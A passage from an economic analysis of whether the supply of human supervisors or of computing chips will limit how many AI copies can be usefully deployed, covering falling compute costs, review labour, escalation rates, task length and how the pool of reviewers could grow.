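Computing costs are falling even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That figure is an average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, described in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

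If people still review everything, cheaper computing makes little difference to the cost of finished work. A 13-fold fall in computing costs would cut GPT-5's bill for a GDPval task from 76 cents to 6, but with $86 of review on top, the total would fall by less than 1%. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article predicted that the cost of completed, checkable work would fall much more slowly than the cost of a benchmark score. The reader gave no data, and there seems to be no comparable record of how review time changes from year to year. At the software firms Chen and Stratton studied, review labour per resolved task rose after the firms adopted agents.

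The number of useful copies also grows more slowly than the 13-fold figure implies, because customers keep switching to newer and more expensive models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold. Prices also fall more slowly as a level of performance gets older. Roodman and Bye estimate that costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

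A firm that no longer needs to check its AI workers' invoices may start giving them contracts, which do need checking. The human time needed for any particular task can then fall every year while the average per task across all the firm's AI work stays the same.

Better models can still greatly reduce the need for supervision. In the test by Chatrath and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 sent 29.6% of hospital questions to a person, which lets the same staff supervise 3.4 times as many copies as they could if they reviewed every answer. If the number of copies grew 4.6-fold a year, that growth would use up the gain in about ten months, so the share of questions sent to a person would have to keep falling.

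The gain is much larger when a field crosses the break-even point and people inspect only a fixed sample. Chips then become the limit in that field almost at once. Fields where errors do little harm will probably cross that point first, so medicine and law could still be short of supervisors after firms have stopped checking most customer service messages.

Longer tasks could also reduce the supervision each copy needs. METR's 50% time horizon grows roughly sevenfold a year. If copies worked at a constant speed and took on tasks seven times as long each year, and each task still took the same time to review, supervision per copy would fall faster than the number of copies rose. If review time grew in proportion to task length, longer tasks would save no supervision. Whether supervisors or chips run out first therefore depends heavily on whether someone can check a month's work about as quickly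 as a day's.

### Whether the supply of supervisors can grow

The number of supervisors is not fixed either. Programmers who write less code can review more of it, as they did at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study. In an Epoch AI and Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed US adults, one in five reported using AI for work they used to give to a colleague or contractor. Presumably many of them now check that work themselves.

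Moving people from doing work to checking it can increase supervision only once. A profession that spends a tenth of its time on review can increase that time at most tenfold. The number of AI copies, growing 4.6-fold a year, would match that increase in about 18 months. The delay would still be valuable, because models and checking tools would keep improving in the meantime.

Higher pay would attract reviewers from other fields, but it would also lead firms to check less. With GDPval's costs and a 10% error rate, checking breaks even when an escaped error costs about $1,220. Doubling reviewers' pay would raise that threshold to about $2,080. The shortage would shrink, but more errors would reach customers.

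Training reviewers takes longer, especially when they need to know a particular system or client. Catalini and colleagues suggest using AI to create realistic practice cases, so that people can gain experience without years of junior work. They also recommend tools that make AI behaviour easier to inspect, which would reduce the time per review, and models that fall back on safe behaviour when unsupervised. Errors that escaped review would then do less harm, so firms could leave more work unchecked.

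The loss of junior jobs will probably reduce the supply of experienced supervisors too slowly to decide whether supervisors or chips run out first in the next few years. A 23-year-old who can't find a junior job now might otherwise have become a senior reviewer in the mid-2030s. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be more than a hundred times as large in four years. A lack of experienced people would matter most in fields that still need human review in the 2030s, perhaps because errors there still do serious damage or the law requires a person to decide.
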